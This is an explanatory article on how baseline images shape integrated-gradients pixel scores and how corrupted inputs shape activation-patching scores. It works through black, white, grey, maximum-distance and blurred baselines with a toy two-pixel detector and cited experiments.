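# Baseline images in feature attribution and what they imply for corrupted images in activation patching

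## Why pixel scores and component scores both need a reference image

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to it. Activation patching instead scores the model's internal components, such as layers, by how much of the output depends on them. Both methods compare the model's behaviour on the input of interest with its behaviour on a second input. For a model that takes images, the second input is usually a reference image, called the baseline in feature attribution and the corrupted image in activation patching. Researchers have not settled on one way to choose either image, and the choice can change which pixels or components score highest.

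### What replaces a missing pixel

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number for each class, called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses Inception V4, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It correctly classifies over 80% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An attribution method treats one of the classifier's outputs, usually the one for the predicted class, as a function f(x) of the image x and gives each pixel a score. A large positive score means that the pixel pushed f(x) up, a large negative score means that it pushed f(x) down, and a score near zero means that it made little difference.

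To say that a pixel made a difference, one needs to compare the image with a case without the pixel. People who blame an event on a cause implicitly make the same kind of comparison, with what would have happened in the cause's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) started from this intuition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, the attribution method that most of the debate about baselines concerns. The difficulty is defining missingness, or what it means for a feature to be absent from an input. In cooperative game theory, where the mathematics of integrated gradients comes from, a player is either in the coalition or out of it, and the game has a value either way. But a network must receive a number in every input position, and a convolutional network in particular needs an image without holes, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point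 out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. The missing pixels therefore have to be replaced with something, usually black, a random colour, noise or a blurred copy of the region.

All of these carry some meaning of their own. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature, where a value of zero would describe a dead patient even though it looks like a natural code for "no information". In images the effect is less obvious but easy to measure. When Jain and colleagues blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. This suggests that the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions had little to do with the original subject. Jain and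 colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

The problem is still open. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), also on medical images, says it is unclear which replacement values are truly neutral.

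Vision transformers offer a partial solution. They cut the image into patches and turn each into a token, a vector that the network processes as one unit, and they can run with some tokens left out. Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens avoids most of the bias, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends it for the same reason. But the smallest region that can be dropped is a whole patch, and a token is either present or absent, so dropping tokens doesn't help methods that need intermediate degrees of presence. Using a vision transformer is also not enough by itself, since the brain-scan classifier that black patches misled was one.

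### Why the plain gradient is not enough

The gradient of the output seems to need no reference image, since it can be computed from the input image alone. It measures how steeply f(x) changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount. Some of the earliest methods for highlighting important pixels used only the gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network that has a single input:

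$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. The output is 1 higher at x = 2 than at x = 0, and only x can account for the difference. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient score for x is zero.

Real classifiers also saturate. When Sturmfels and colleagues faded a photograph in from the baseline, Inception V4's output for the correct class rose early and then hardly changed. At the full photograph, a small change to a pixel has almost no effect on the output, even if the network depends heavily on that pixel. The gradient therefore measures the effect of small changes near the image, which differs from a pixel's contribution to the output. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) attributes this problem to the lack of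 a baseline. A contribution has to be measured relative to a baseline, just as a car's speed has to be measured relative to something treated as stationary.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) keeps the gradient but collects it all the way from the baseline x′ to the image x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

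The expression x′ + α(x − x′) blends the two images, going from the baseline at α = 0 to the actual image at α = 1. With a black baseline, the blends in between are darkened copies of the photograph. The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to pixel i at one blend, and the integral averages these slopes over the whole path. Multiplying this average by x_i − x′_i, the difference in pixel i between the image and the baseline, gives the part of the output's change attributed to pixel i. A pixel with the same value in both images therefore scores exactly zero, however the network uses it.

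In the one-input example, the distance is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

That the score matches the rise is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a short proof that the IG scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). If g(α) is the output at blend α, then by the chain rule the slope of g is the sum over all pixels of (x_i − x′_i) times the derivative for that pixel. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores.

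The proof of completeness holds for any baseline, so completeness cannot be used to distinguish a good baseline from a bad one. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together, each has an average slope of 1/2, and each scores 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature does not move and scores 0, while the second scores 1. The model, the input and the total are the same in both cases, and each set of scores is correct for its own baseline.

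Under completeness, the pixel scores also divide up a difference, f(x) − f(x′), which is close to the full output f(x) only when f(x′) is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that the baseline gets a near-zero score, and report that a black image does for most object-recognition networks. But when Cui and Fan fed an all-black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, it still produced boxes and class scores. For a model like that, the pixel scores account only for the difference between its output on the photograph and its output on black.

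In practice nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced blends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Completeness then lets one check the approximation by adding up the approximate scores, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increasing m if the gap is large. In the one-input example, the true score is 1, and five steps give 0.8 while 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation system. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500.

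*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, the gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. The check therefore measures error in the total and can miss errors in individual scores that cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests a related method, which divides the output change among paths through the network. Over 1,012 images with a black baseline, the gap started below 1% of the output difference and shrank quickly with more steps. At 64 steps, the top-ranked paths overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps on the vast majority of images. When it matters which pixels rank highest, it helps to test the ranking as well as the sum.

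### Activation patching

An activation is a value, or a vector of values, that a network computes on the way from input to output. Activation patching measures how much an activation matters by copying it from one run of the network into another. Copying it back into the run it came from would change nothing, so the method needs a second run with a different output.

Researchers worked out the procedure on language models, and the text version is the easiest to follow. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs:

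1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter stores all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that stand for "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the same noisy input, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its stored clean value and lets the computation continue from there.

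If "Seattle" comes back in the patched run, the restored activation carries information needed for the answer. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position gives a map of the model. Each entry requires its own forward pass, so a fine-grained map of a large model takes a lot of compute, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes.

The same three runs work for a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and produces text. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves the question intact and corrupts the vectors that carry the image enough to reduce accuracy to chance. It then restores one component at a time. The second input can also be undamaged and use the same image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) runs a VLM twice on the same image with different prompts and patches activations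 from each run into the other, so the prompt serves as the reference.

The patching effect is the distance by which the patched run moves the output away from its corrupted value. The simplest measure is the probability P of the correct answer r:

$$P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$$

The alternative is the logit difference, LD = logit(r) − logit(r′), where r′ is a wrong answer, ideally the one that would be right for the corrupted input. In Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, one clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and its corrupted partner about the Colosseum, so r is "Paris" and r′ is "Rome". The effect is then

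$$LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for two reasons. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help the model pick the right name, and its contribution cancels out in the difference. Probability also can't fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful component could lower that average by at most 0.03. Two components were known to hurt performance, and the logit difference detected both while probability missed one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) adds that logits vary more smoothly across patching conditions and so give a steadier score.

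A raw effect is hard to compare across examples, because some corruptions do more damage than others. The usual remedy is to divide by the total effect, which is the difference in output between the clean and the corrupted run:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, and 0 means it had no effect. The same division works for probabilities. Over 1,000 factual statements, Meng and colleagues measured an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, and restoring a single activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. The ratio of the two averages is about 0.47, so one activation recovered nearly half of the probability lost to the noise.

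The corrupted run appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio, so a different corrupted input can change a component's score even though the component and the clean image stay the same. If the corruption barely affects the output, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. The scores of separate components also need not add up to 1. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring those layers one by one.

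### A two-pixel detector

Real classifiers have far too many pixels for anyone to follow a score by hand, so it helps to have a model small enough for mental arithmetic. Take an invented detector with two inputs, one pixel from an object and one from the background behind it, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

$$f = \max(0,\ \text{background} - \text{object})$$

The output f is positive when the object is darker than its surroundings, and zero otherwise. For a black whale on a white sea, the background pixel is 1, the object pixel is 0, and f = 1. This result depends on both the whale's darkness and the sea's brightness, so a reader might reasonably expect both pixels to get some credit. Whether they do depends on the reference image, and later sections compute the scores under each reference.

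The baseline and the corrupted image thus play the same role in their two methods, since each is the reference against which a score is computed. Meng and colleagues even call their second run the "baseline corrupted run".

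## The black image and other single-colour baselines

### Why the original baseline was black

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image, in which every pixel intensity is zero, as the baseline for both of their image networks. They chose it partly because most object-recognition networks give a black image a near-zero score, which is what they check for in a baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", which in their view a black image does because it contains no objects. A near-zero score alone does not guarantee this. For example, someone could make a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" falls to zero. If the altered photograph then served as the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the pixel scores would partly reflect the microscope.

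"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that an image of pure noise, like a black image, contains no objects. It prefers black because black may give cleaner edges in the finished map, but it reports no experiment comparing the two. One forward pass can check whether the model's prediction on a black image is neutral, but the claim that the image contains no signal rests on what people see in it. The paper has a stronger argument for using the all-zero vector as the baseline in text networks. Training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so the all-zero vector is the limit of unimportance. Training does not push unimportant pixels towards black in a comparable way.

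Many gradient implementations use a vector of zeros as the reference, according to Sarpong and Commey. A "zero baseline" in a paper can mean either a black or a grey image, depending on the preprocessing. Software often subtracts the average colour of the training images before passing a photograph to the network, and zeros then represent that average colour, usually a dull grey.

### Pixels of the baseline colour score zero

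With a black baseline, the difference x_i − x′_i in the formula for integrated gradients is the pixel's own brightness. A black pixel has brightness 0, so its score is 0 whatever the average slope along the path. The map will therefore leave a killer whale's black back blank, even if the network relies heavily on it to tell the animal from a grey whale. The map that Sturmfels and colleagues computed for a killer whale does leave out the black parts. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem with a black beetle, whose centre got no credit while bright pixels in the background did.

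Very dark pixels also tend to get low scores. If two pixels have the same average slope, one with brightness 0.9 scores 18 times as much as one with brightness 0.05. In a colour image the rule applies to each channel separately, so a pure red pixel can get a score only for its red value.

Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a reading of 0, the model predicts a high risk, and a doctor runs integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline to find out why. Blood sugar gets a score of zero, even though the reading would be fatal, because its difference from the baseline is 0 − 0. With a healthy reading as the baseline, blood sugar could get a large score.

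Changing the baseline's colour only changes which pixels receive zero attribution. A white baseline gives zero attribution to white pixels, and a green one to pixels of that exact green. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses Inception V4 to illustrate the general point that any constant baseline makes its own colour unimportant by definition.

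The two-pixel detector, f = max(0, background − object), outputs 1 for the black whale on a white sea, and this example shows how credit shifts between the pixels. Where f is positive, its slope is 1 with respect to the background pixel and −1 with respect to the object pixel.

With a black baseline, the background rises from 0 to 1 along the path and scores 1 × 1 = 1, while the object stays at 0 and scores 0 × (−1) = 0. With a white baseline, the background stays at 1 and scores 0, while the object falls from 1 to 0 and scores (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. With a mid-grey baseline, every pixel changes by 0.5 and scores 0.5.

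| Baseline | Background score | Object score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In general, a uniform baseline of brightness c assigns an attribution of 1 − c to the background and c to the object. A researcher could therefore give the object any share of the credit, from none to all, by choosing the shade. All these baselines satisfy completeness, and they pass the neutrality check because the output on each is exactly 0. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in real networks in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. Baselines that are neutral for the network can still lead to very different attributions.

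### The case for giving the baseline colour no credit

This behaviour has a reasonable defence. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the inventors of integrated gradients acknowledged it, and that it follows from the purpose of a baseline. If the baseline represents missing features, a good method should not highlight missing features as important. On this view, the zero for the whale's back is correct because the back matches the black baseline and so counts as missing.

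The defence depends on black meaning "nothing there" to the network, which the formula cannot establish. Morasso and colleagues cite Ancona and colleagues' observation that a baseline has to come from the ordinary range of inputs, so the same value can be either a placeholder for an absent feature or a real measurement. The patient's blood sugar of 0 and the black of the whale are both real measurements.

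The two-pixel detector responds only to contrast. Adding the same brightness to both pixels leaves their difference, and hence the output, unchanged, so no particular shade marks a pixel as absent. When a black baseline gives the object no credit, this is only because the researcher chose to treat black as absence.

A natural way to test whether a baseline carries information for a trained network is to give the network the baseline image as input. If the baseline carries no information, the logits should be nearly equal across classes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested several common baselines this way and found that the model confidently predicted a class for most of them. This is consistent with the near-zero scores that Sundararajan and colleagues reported, since their check concerns only the class being explained. A black image can score near zero for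 "elephant" and high for another class.

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that a black image is usually a statistical outlier for a pretrained model, so an explanation relative to it may be irrelevant to real photographs. It also suggests that there may be no fixed baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. Black was not neutral even in brain scans, where the defence of it is most plausible because black is the normal background around the head. The tumour classifier that switched to "healthy" under black patches was classifying such scans.

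### Averaging black and white, and using the mean colour

Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed running integrated gradients once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and combining the results. They point out that the distances from a pixel of brightness x to the two baselines always add up to 1:

$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1$$

Every pixel should therefore have an equal chance of contributing, whatever its brightness. On the black beetle, the combined map highlighted both dark and bright pixels.

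To measure the improvement, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each photograph, restored the highest-scoring pixels first, and tracked the classifier's accuracy as the image regained information. A larger area under the resulting curve means the map ranked useful pixels higher. Using both black and white baselines instead of black alone raised the area from 0.527 to 0.579 on ResNet-50 and from 0.576 to 0.634 on an Inception network. Averaging over four random baselines did better on ResNet-50 (0.636) and about equally well on Inception (0.638). The team still preferred black and white because it takes half as many runs and gives the same map every time.

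The argument from distances has a gap, because it adds the sizes of the two factors and ignores their signs. In the formula for integrated gradients the factors are x − 0, which is positive or zero, and x − 1, which is negative or zero. If a pixel's average slope is the same number s on both paths, its averaged score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[x s + (x - 1)s\big] = \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)s$$

This average is the score that a mid-grey baseline would give, so the blind spot moves to mid-grey pixels, which score zero. In the two-pixel detector, suppose the whale is mid-grey (0.5) and the sea is white (1), giving an output of 0.5. The whale pixel scores −0.5 from black and +0.5 from white, which average to zero, and the sea gets all the credit. In a real network the slopes on the two paths generally differ, so the cancellation is seldom exact, but it can be.

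It is also unclear why the average should include only black and white. Sturmfels and colleagues raise this question about any average of constant colours. Adding red or blue images, or weighting black more heavily than white, would change the scores again, and completeness would still hold.

Averaging over baselines also doesn't change the path from each one. Kapishnikov and colleagues built a function of two pixels that equals 1 when both have the mid-grey value 127 and takes random values below 0.5 at the other points of a grid, with smooth interpolation in between. At the peak, a small change to either pixel makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally. Integrated gradients can still give one of them a score of zero, because the score depends on the random values along the path from the baseline. A path from a white baseline crosses values that are just as arbitrary. Kapishnikov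 and colleagues therefore added up pixel scores over whole regions, since the two pixels' scores always sum to 1 even when the split between them is unreliable.

The mean colour of the training images is another common choice. It is less extreme than black, and Morasso and colleagues report that Arras and colleagues got better results with the mean image and with mean channel values than with zeros, which performed poorly. Like any constant baseline, though, it can hide the importance of pixels that match it, and a flat grey image looks no more like a photograph than a black one does. *FRInGe* (2026) still describes baseline choice as a recurring practical challenge for integrated gradients, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that the method's measured quality differs strongly between zero, mean and blurred baselines.

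### Blacked-out patches

Some attribution methods paint over part of an image, which can cause what Jain and colleagues named missingness bias. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and removed the patches step by step. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

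They removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient. Removing the least salient patches first is the most informative test, because it initially leaves most of the evidence for the correct class in place. ResNet-50 still changed its predictions quickly, which suggests that the black squares themselves were responsible. The transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and when it did change, it usually moved to a related class. When parts of a flatworm photograph were removed, ResNet-50 predicted a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while the transformer predicted a flatworm or a sea slug.

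To see how this affects attribution, Jain and colleagues used LIME, which switches off random sets of patches, records the output each time, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the patch scores. They filled the switched-off patches with each of eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue to 0 or 1, and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. They then tested the rankings by blacking out the top patches. Using LIME's ranking changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as using a random one, so a developer could not have judged from this test whether the explanation was any good.

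Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. The bias was smaller for very large patches, and it fell considerably when Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. However, an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original.

Vision transformers did better partly for reasons unrelated to dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues painted the patches black for ViT-S, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. These experiments bear more directly on LIME than on integrated gradients. A path from a black baseline passes through evenly darkened copies of the photograph, which contain no sharp black squares that a network might classify as a crossword. Darkened photographs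 may cause other distortions, but the patch experiments do not measure them.

Later results for transformers are less encouraging. Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right is zero when the two sets of class frequencies are identical, and grows as they differ more. On one of three collections of medical images, a vision transformer had a bias of 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with patches filled with the mean colour, and 0.150 with patches masked inside the transformer, following Jain and colleagues.

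Sridhar and colleagues reduced the figure to about 0.009 with a much simpler correction called MCal. They leave the classifier unchanged, collect its logits z on masked images, and fit a matrix W and a vector b so that the prediction from the corrected logits Wz + b matches the classifier's prediction on the unmasked image. The fitting problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output, which a linear adjustment can undo without retraining.

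That conclusion may be too strong. The measure counts every shift in class frequencies, including legitimate ones, such as a change to "healthy" when a mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, so lost evidence cannot explain all of it. But they also fitted MCal to bring masked predictions back to the clean ones, which is close to optimising the measure directly. And as with retraining, the resulting scores explain the corrected classifier rather than the original.

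Picard and colleagues describe a more basic conflict between two goals. A good baseline should remove the information in a region, which they measure by the fall in the logits, and keep the image in distribution, which they measure by its distance from the nearest familiar example in the network's internal features. Among the baselines they tested, those that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution, and none did well on both measures. They argue that a baseline should depend on the model but not on the image. A constant colour meets only the second condition, because it is the same for every image and every network.

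## Baselines made from the image itself: maximum distance and blur

A constant-colour baseline cannot show the importance of pixels that match it, and there is no neutral way to pick the colour. An alternative is to compute the baseline from the image being explained. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines two such baselines. One moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, and the other blurs the image until its details disappear.

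### The farthest valid image

The maximum-distance baseline is the image that lies farthest from the input in L1 distance while keeping every value in the valid range. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all colour channels of all pixels:

$$\|x - x'\|_1 = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

Each term involves a single channel, so one can maximise the terms separately by setting each channel to whichever end of its range is farther away. On a scale from 0 to 1, a channel at 0.3 gets the baseline value 1, and a channel at 0.8 gets 0. A channel at 0.5 is equally far from both ends, so either value works.

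With the maximum-distance baseline, every channel differs from its baseline by at least 0.5, so no pixel scores zero because it matches its baseline. Brightness still has some influence, because the difference is 1 for a black or white pixel and only 0.5 for a mid-grey one. If their average slopes are equally steep, the black pixel's score is twice the mid-grey pixel's, which is a far smaller imbalance than under a black baseline.

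The maximum-distance baseline resembles a photographic negative, which replaces each value x with 1 − x, but it pushes every channel all the way to 0 or 1. The result has at most eight colours, and a black whale on a bright sea becomes a white whale on a black sea with its outline intact. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that such an image contains a lot of information about the original, so the scores no longer explain the prediction relative to a lack of information.

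For the two-pixel detector, f = max(0, background − object), the image is (1, 0) with the background first, and the maximum-distance baseline is (0, 1). Along the path the background rises to α while the object falls to 1 − α, so the output is max(0, 2α − 1). It stays at zero for the first half of the path and climbs to 1 over the second half. The average slopes are 1/2 for the background and −1/2 for the object, which gives

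$$\text{background: } (1 - 0) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad \text{object: } (0 - 1) \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.5$$

Both pixels get credit, as one might hope, but this depends on the detector ignoring white whales on black seas. Suppose it responded to contrast in either direction, with f = |background − object|. The output would then be 1 on both the image and the baseline, so the pixels' scores would have to sum to zero. The output would fall over the first half of the path and rise over the second, so the slopes would cancel and each pixel would score zero, even though these two pixels are the detector's only inputs.

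*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) objects to the leftover outlines and grey values and tests whether they matter. Tan replaced the pixels that had positive scores and measured how much less certain the network became, so a higher figure means a better map. On handwritten digits with a fully connected network, the average was 0.131 for the maximum-distance baseline, 0.274 for a blurred baseline and 0.010 for random scores. With a convolutional network, the average was 0.382 for maximum distance and 0.517 for blur.

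Tan takes this as support for the view that integrated gradients has less left to attribute when the baseline contains more of the image. But some of the deficit on the digits may come from the white background. The digits are white on black, so their maximum-distance images have a white background, and a plain white baseline also did badly (0.188 and 0.446). However, Tan reports that maximum distance consistently came last among the non-uniform baselines, and the tests included a network trained on small colour photographs.

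### Blur as deletion

The case for blur comes from a different kind of explanation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose deletion makes a classifier lose the object. They gave every pixel a mask value m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and minimised

$$\lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

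The first term penalizes the amount deleted, with weight λ. The second is the score of class c on the edited image Φ(x; m), which depends on how we define deleting a region. Fong and Vedaldi wanted edits that resemble what could happen when a picture is taken, and they considered replacing the region with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of itself.

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

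$$x'_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here d is the distance between two pixels, and the kernel width σ sets how far the averaging reaches. A pixel at distance σ gets 61% of the central pixel's weight, and one at 3σ gets about 1%. The blur removes details much smaller than σ and leaves larger shapes as soft patches. Fong and Vedaldi used a σ of 10 pixels for their strongest blur, which makes a photograph very blurry.

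Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because the alternatives let the optimiser lower the class score without deleting the object. In one photograph, the optimiser produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of painting over a pole with a constant colour, and these shapes lowered the score without touching the pole. Constant colours and noise make such shapes easy to produce because they can create strong colour contrasts, which blur does much less readily. As further safeguards, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask at random during optimisation and forced it to be smooth.

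The regions they found did not depend on blur either. They simplified the learned masks for 5,000 ImageNet photographs and used them to delete regions by all three methods. The class scores fell quickly with each method.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adopted the idea by blurring the whole photograph and using the result as the baseline for integrated gradients. The argument about sharp contrasts does not carry over, since the path from a black baseline has no hard-edged patches either. The intuition that a blurred picture is missing its information does carry over, but it is based on human sight, and the blurred image may still contain a good deal of information that the network can use.

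### Smooth regions and edges

With a blurred baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is the difference between a pixel and the average of its neighbourhood. The difference is large at edges and in fine texture, and close to zero in smooth regions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls this a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning the parts of an image where brightness changes over short distances.

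We can calculate the size of the bias for a straight edge between a black whale and a white sea. With σ = 20, as in that article's tests, a whale pixel at the edge has a blurred value of about 0.5, one 20 pixels inside the whale has 0.16, and one 40 pixels inside has 0.02. If the average slopes are equal, the pixel at the edge scores about 22 times as much as the one 40 pixels inside. The middle of the whale's back therefore goes nearly blank, as it did with a black baseline, but with blur a smooth back of any colour would fade in the same way.

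A larger σ moves the blank area further inwards, but the factor still behaves like an edge detector that does not depend on the network. Some of the sharp outline in an attribution map comes from this factor, so the outline is weak evidence that the network relied on the object's shape.

### How much blur is enough

Blur can also leave too much of the original image in the baseline. In the two-pixel detector, averaging the pixels completely gives (0.5, 0.5). Blurring them half as much gives (0.75, 0.25), where the detector already outputs 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so only 0.5 is left to distribute. The slopes are 1 and −1 along the whole path. The first pixel rises by 0.25 and the second falls by 0.25, so each scores 0.25.

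| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Background score | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half blur (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full blur (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The half-blurred baseline satisfies completeness and gives the two pixels equal shares, as full blur does, so the map does not show that half of the output is unaccounted for. Running the detector on the baseline does show this. The maximum-distance baseline passes the same check because this detector outputs 0 on it, even though the whale is clearly visible.

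The two baselines have opposite weaknesses. The maximum-distance image differs from the photograph at every pixel but may not remove any information, since an inverted photograph of a whale still shows a whale. A strong blur removes detail but may leave some pixels unchanged, because those in a smooth region already equal their local average. A baseline therefore has to be checked both for how many pixels it changes and for how much information it removes. Full blur passes both checks in the detector, but only because neither pixel has the average brightness.

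DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, also requires a choice of baseline, which it calls the reference input. The method, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network on both the input and the reference and records how much each neuron's activation changes between the two. It then propagates the output difference back through the network in a single pass. At a simple nonlinearity, the basic rule multiplies by the ratio Δy/Δx, the neuron's change in output divided by its change in input, where integrated gradients would average many slopes. The final scores add up to the output difference, as under completeness. On the half-blurred detector the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and each pixel again scores 0.25.

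According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the DeepLIFT paper lists a blurred copy of the original image among its possible references. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used all zeros, the background value of those images. For DNA, they tried a reference with the average frequency of each letter, and also tried several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the resulting scores. Shuffling a sequence is roughly like blurring a photograph, because it keeps the overall composition but destroys local patterns, which in DNA are the short sequences that proteins bind to.

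They advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A blurred reference is suitable for finding which details led the network to its decision, given the rough layout of the scene, but not for finding whether the layout alone was enough.

### Integrating over levels of blur

Integrated gradients with a blurred baseline follows a straight line, so every step along the path mixes the blurred photograph with some of the sharp one. A tenth of the way along, the finest details are already present at a tenth of the contrast that the blur removed. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, proposed a path on which the photograph gradually comes into focus instead. If L(t) is the image at blur level t, their method, Blur IG, gives pixel i the score

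$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{t=\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L(t))}{\partial L_i(t)} \, \frac{\partial L_i(t)}{\partial t}\, dt$$

The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to pixel i at the current level of blur. The second is how fast that pixel changes as the blur decreases, and it replaces x_i − x′_i. Large shapes appear early on the path and fine texture appears last, so one can record the scale at which the output rises.

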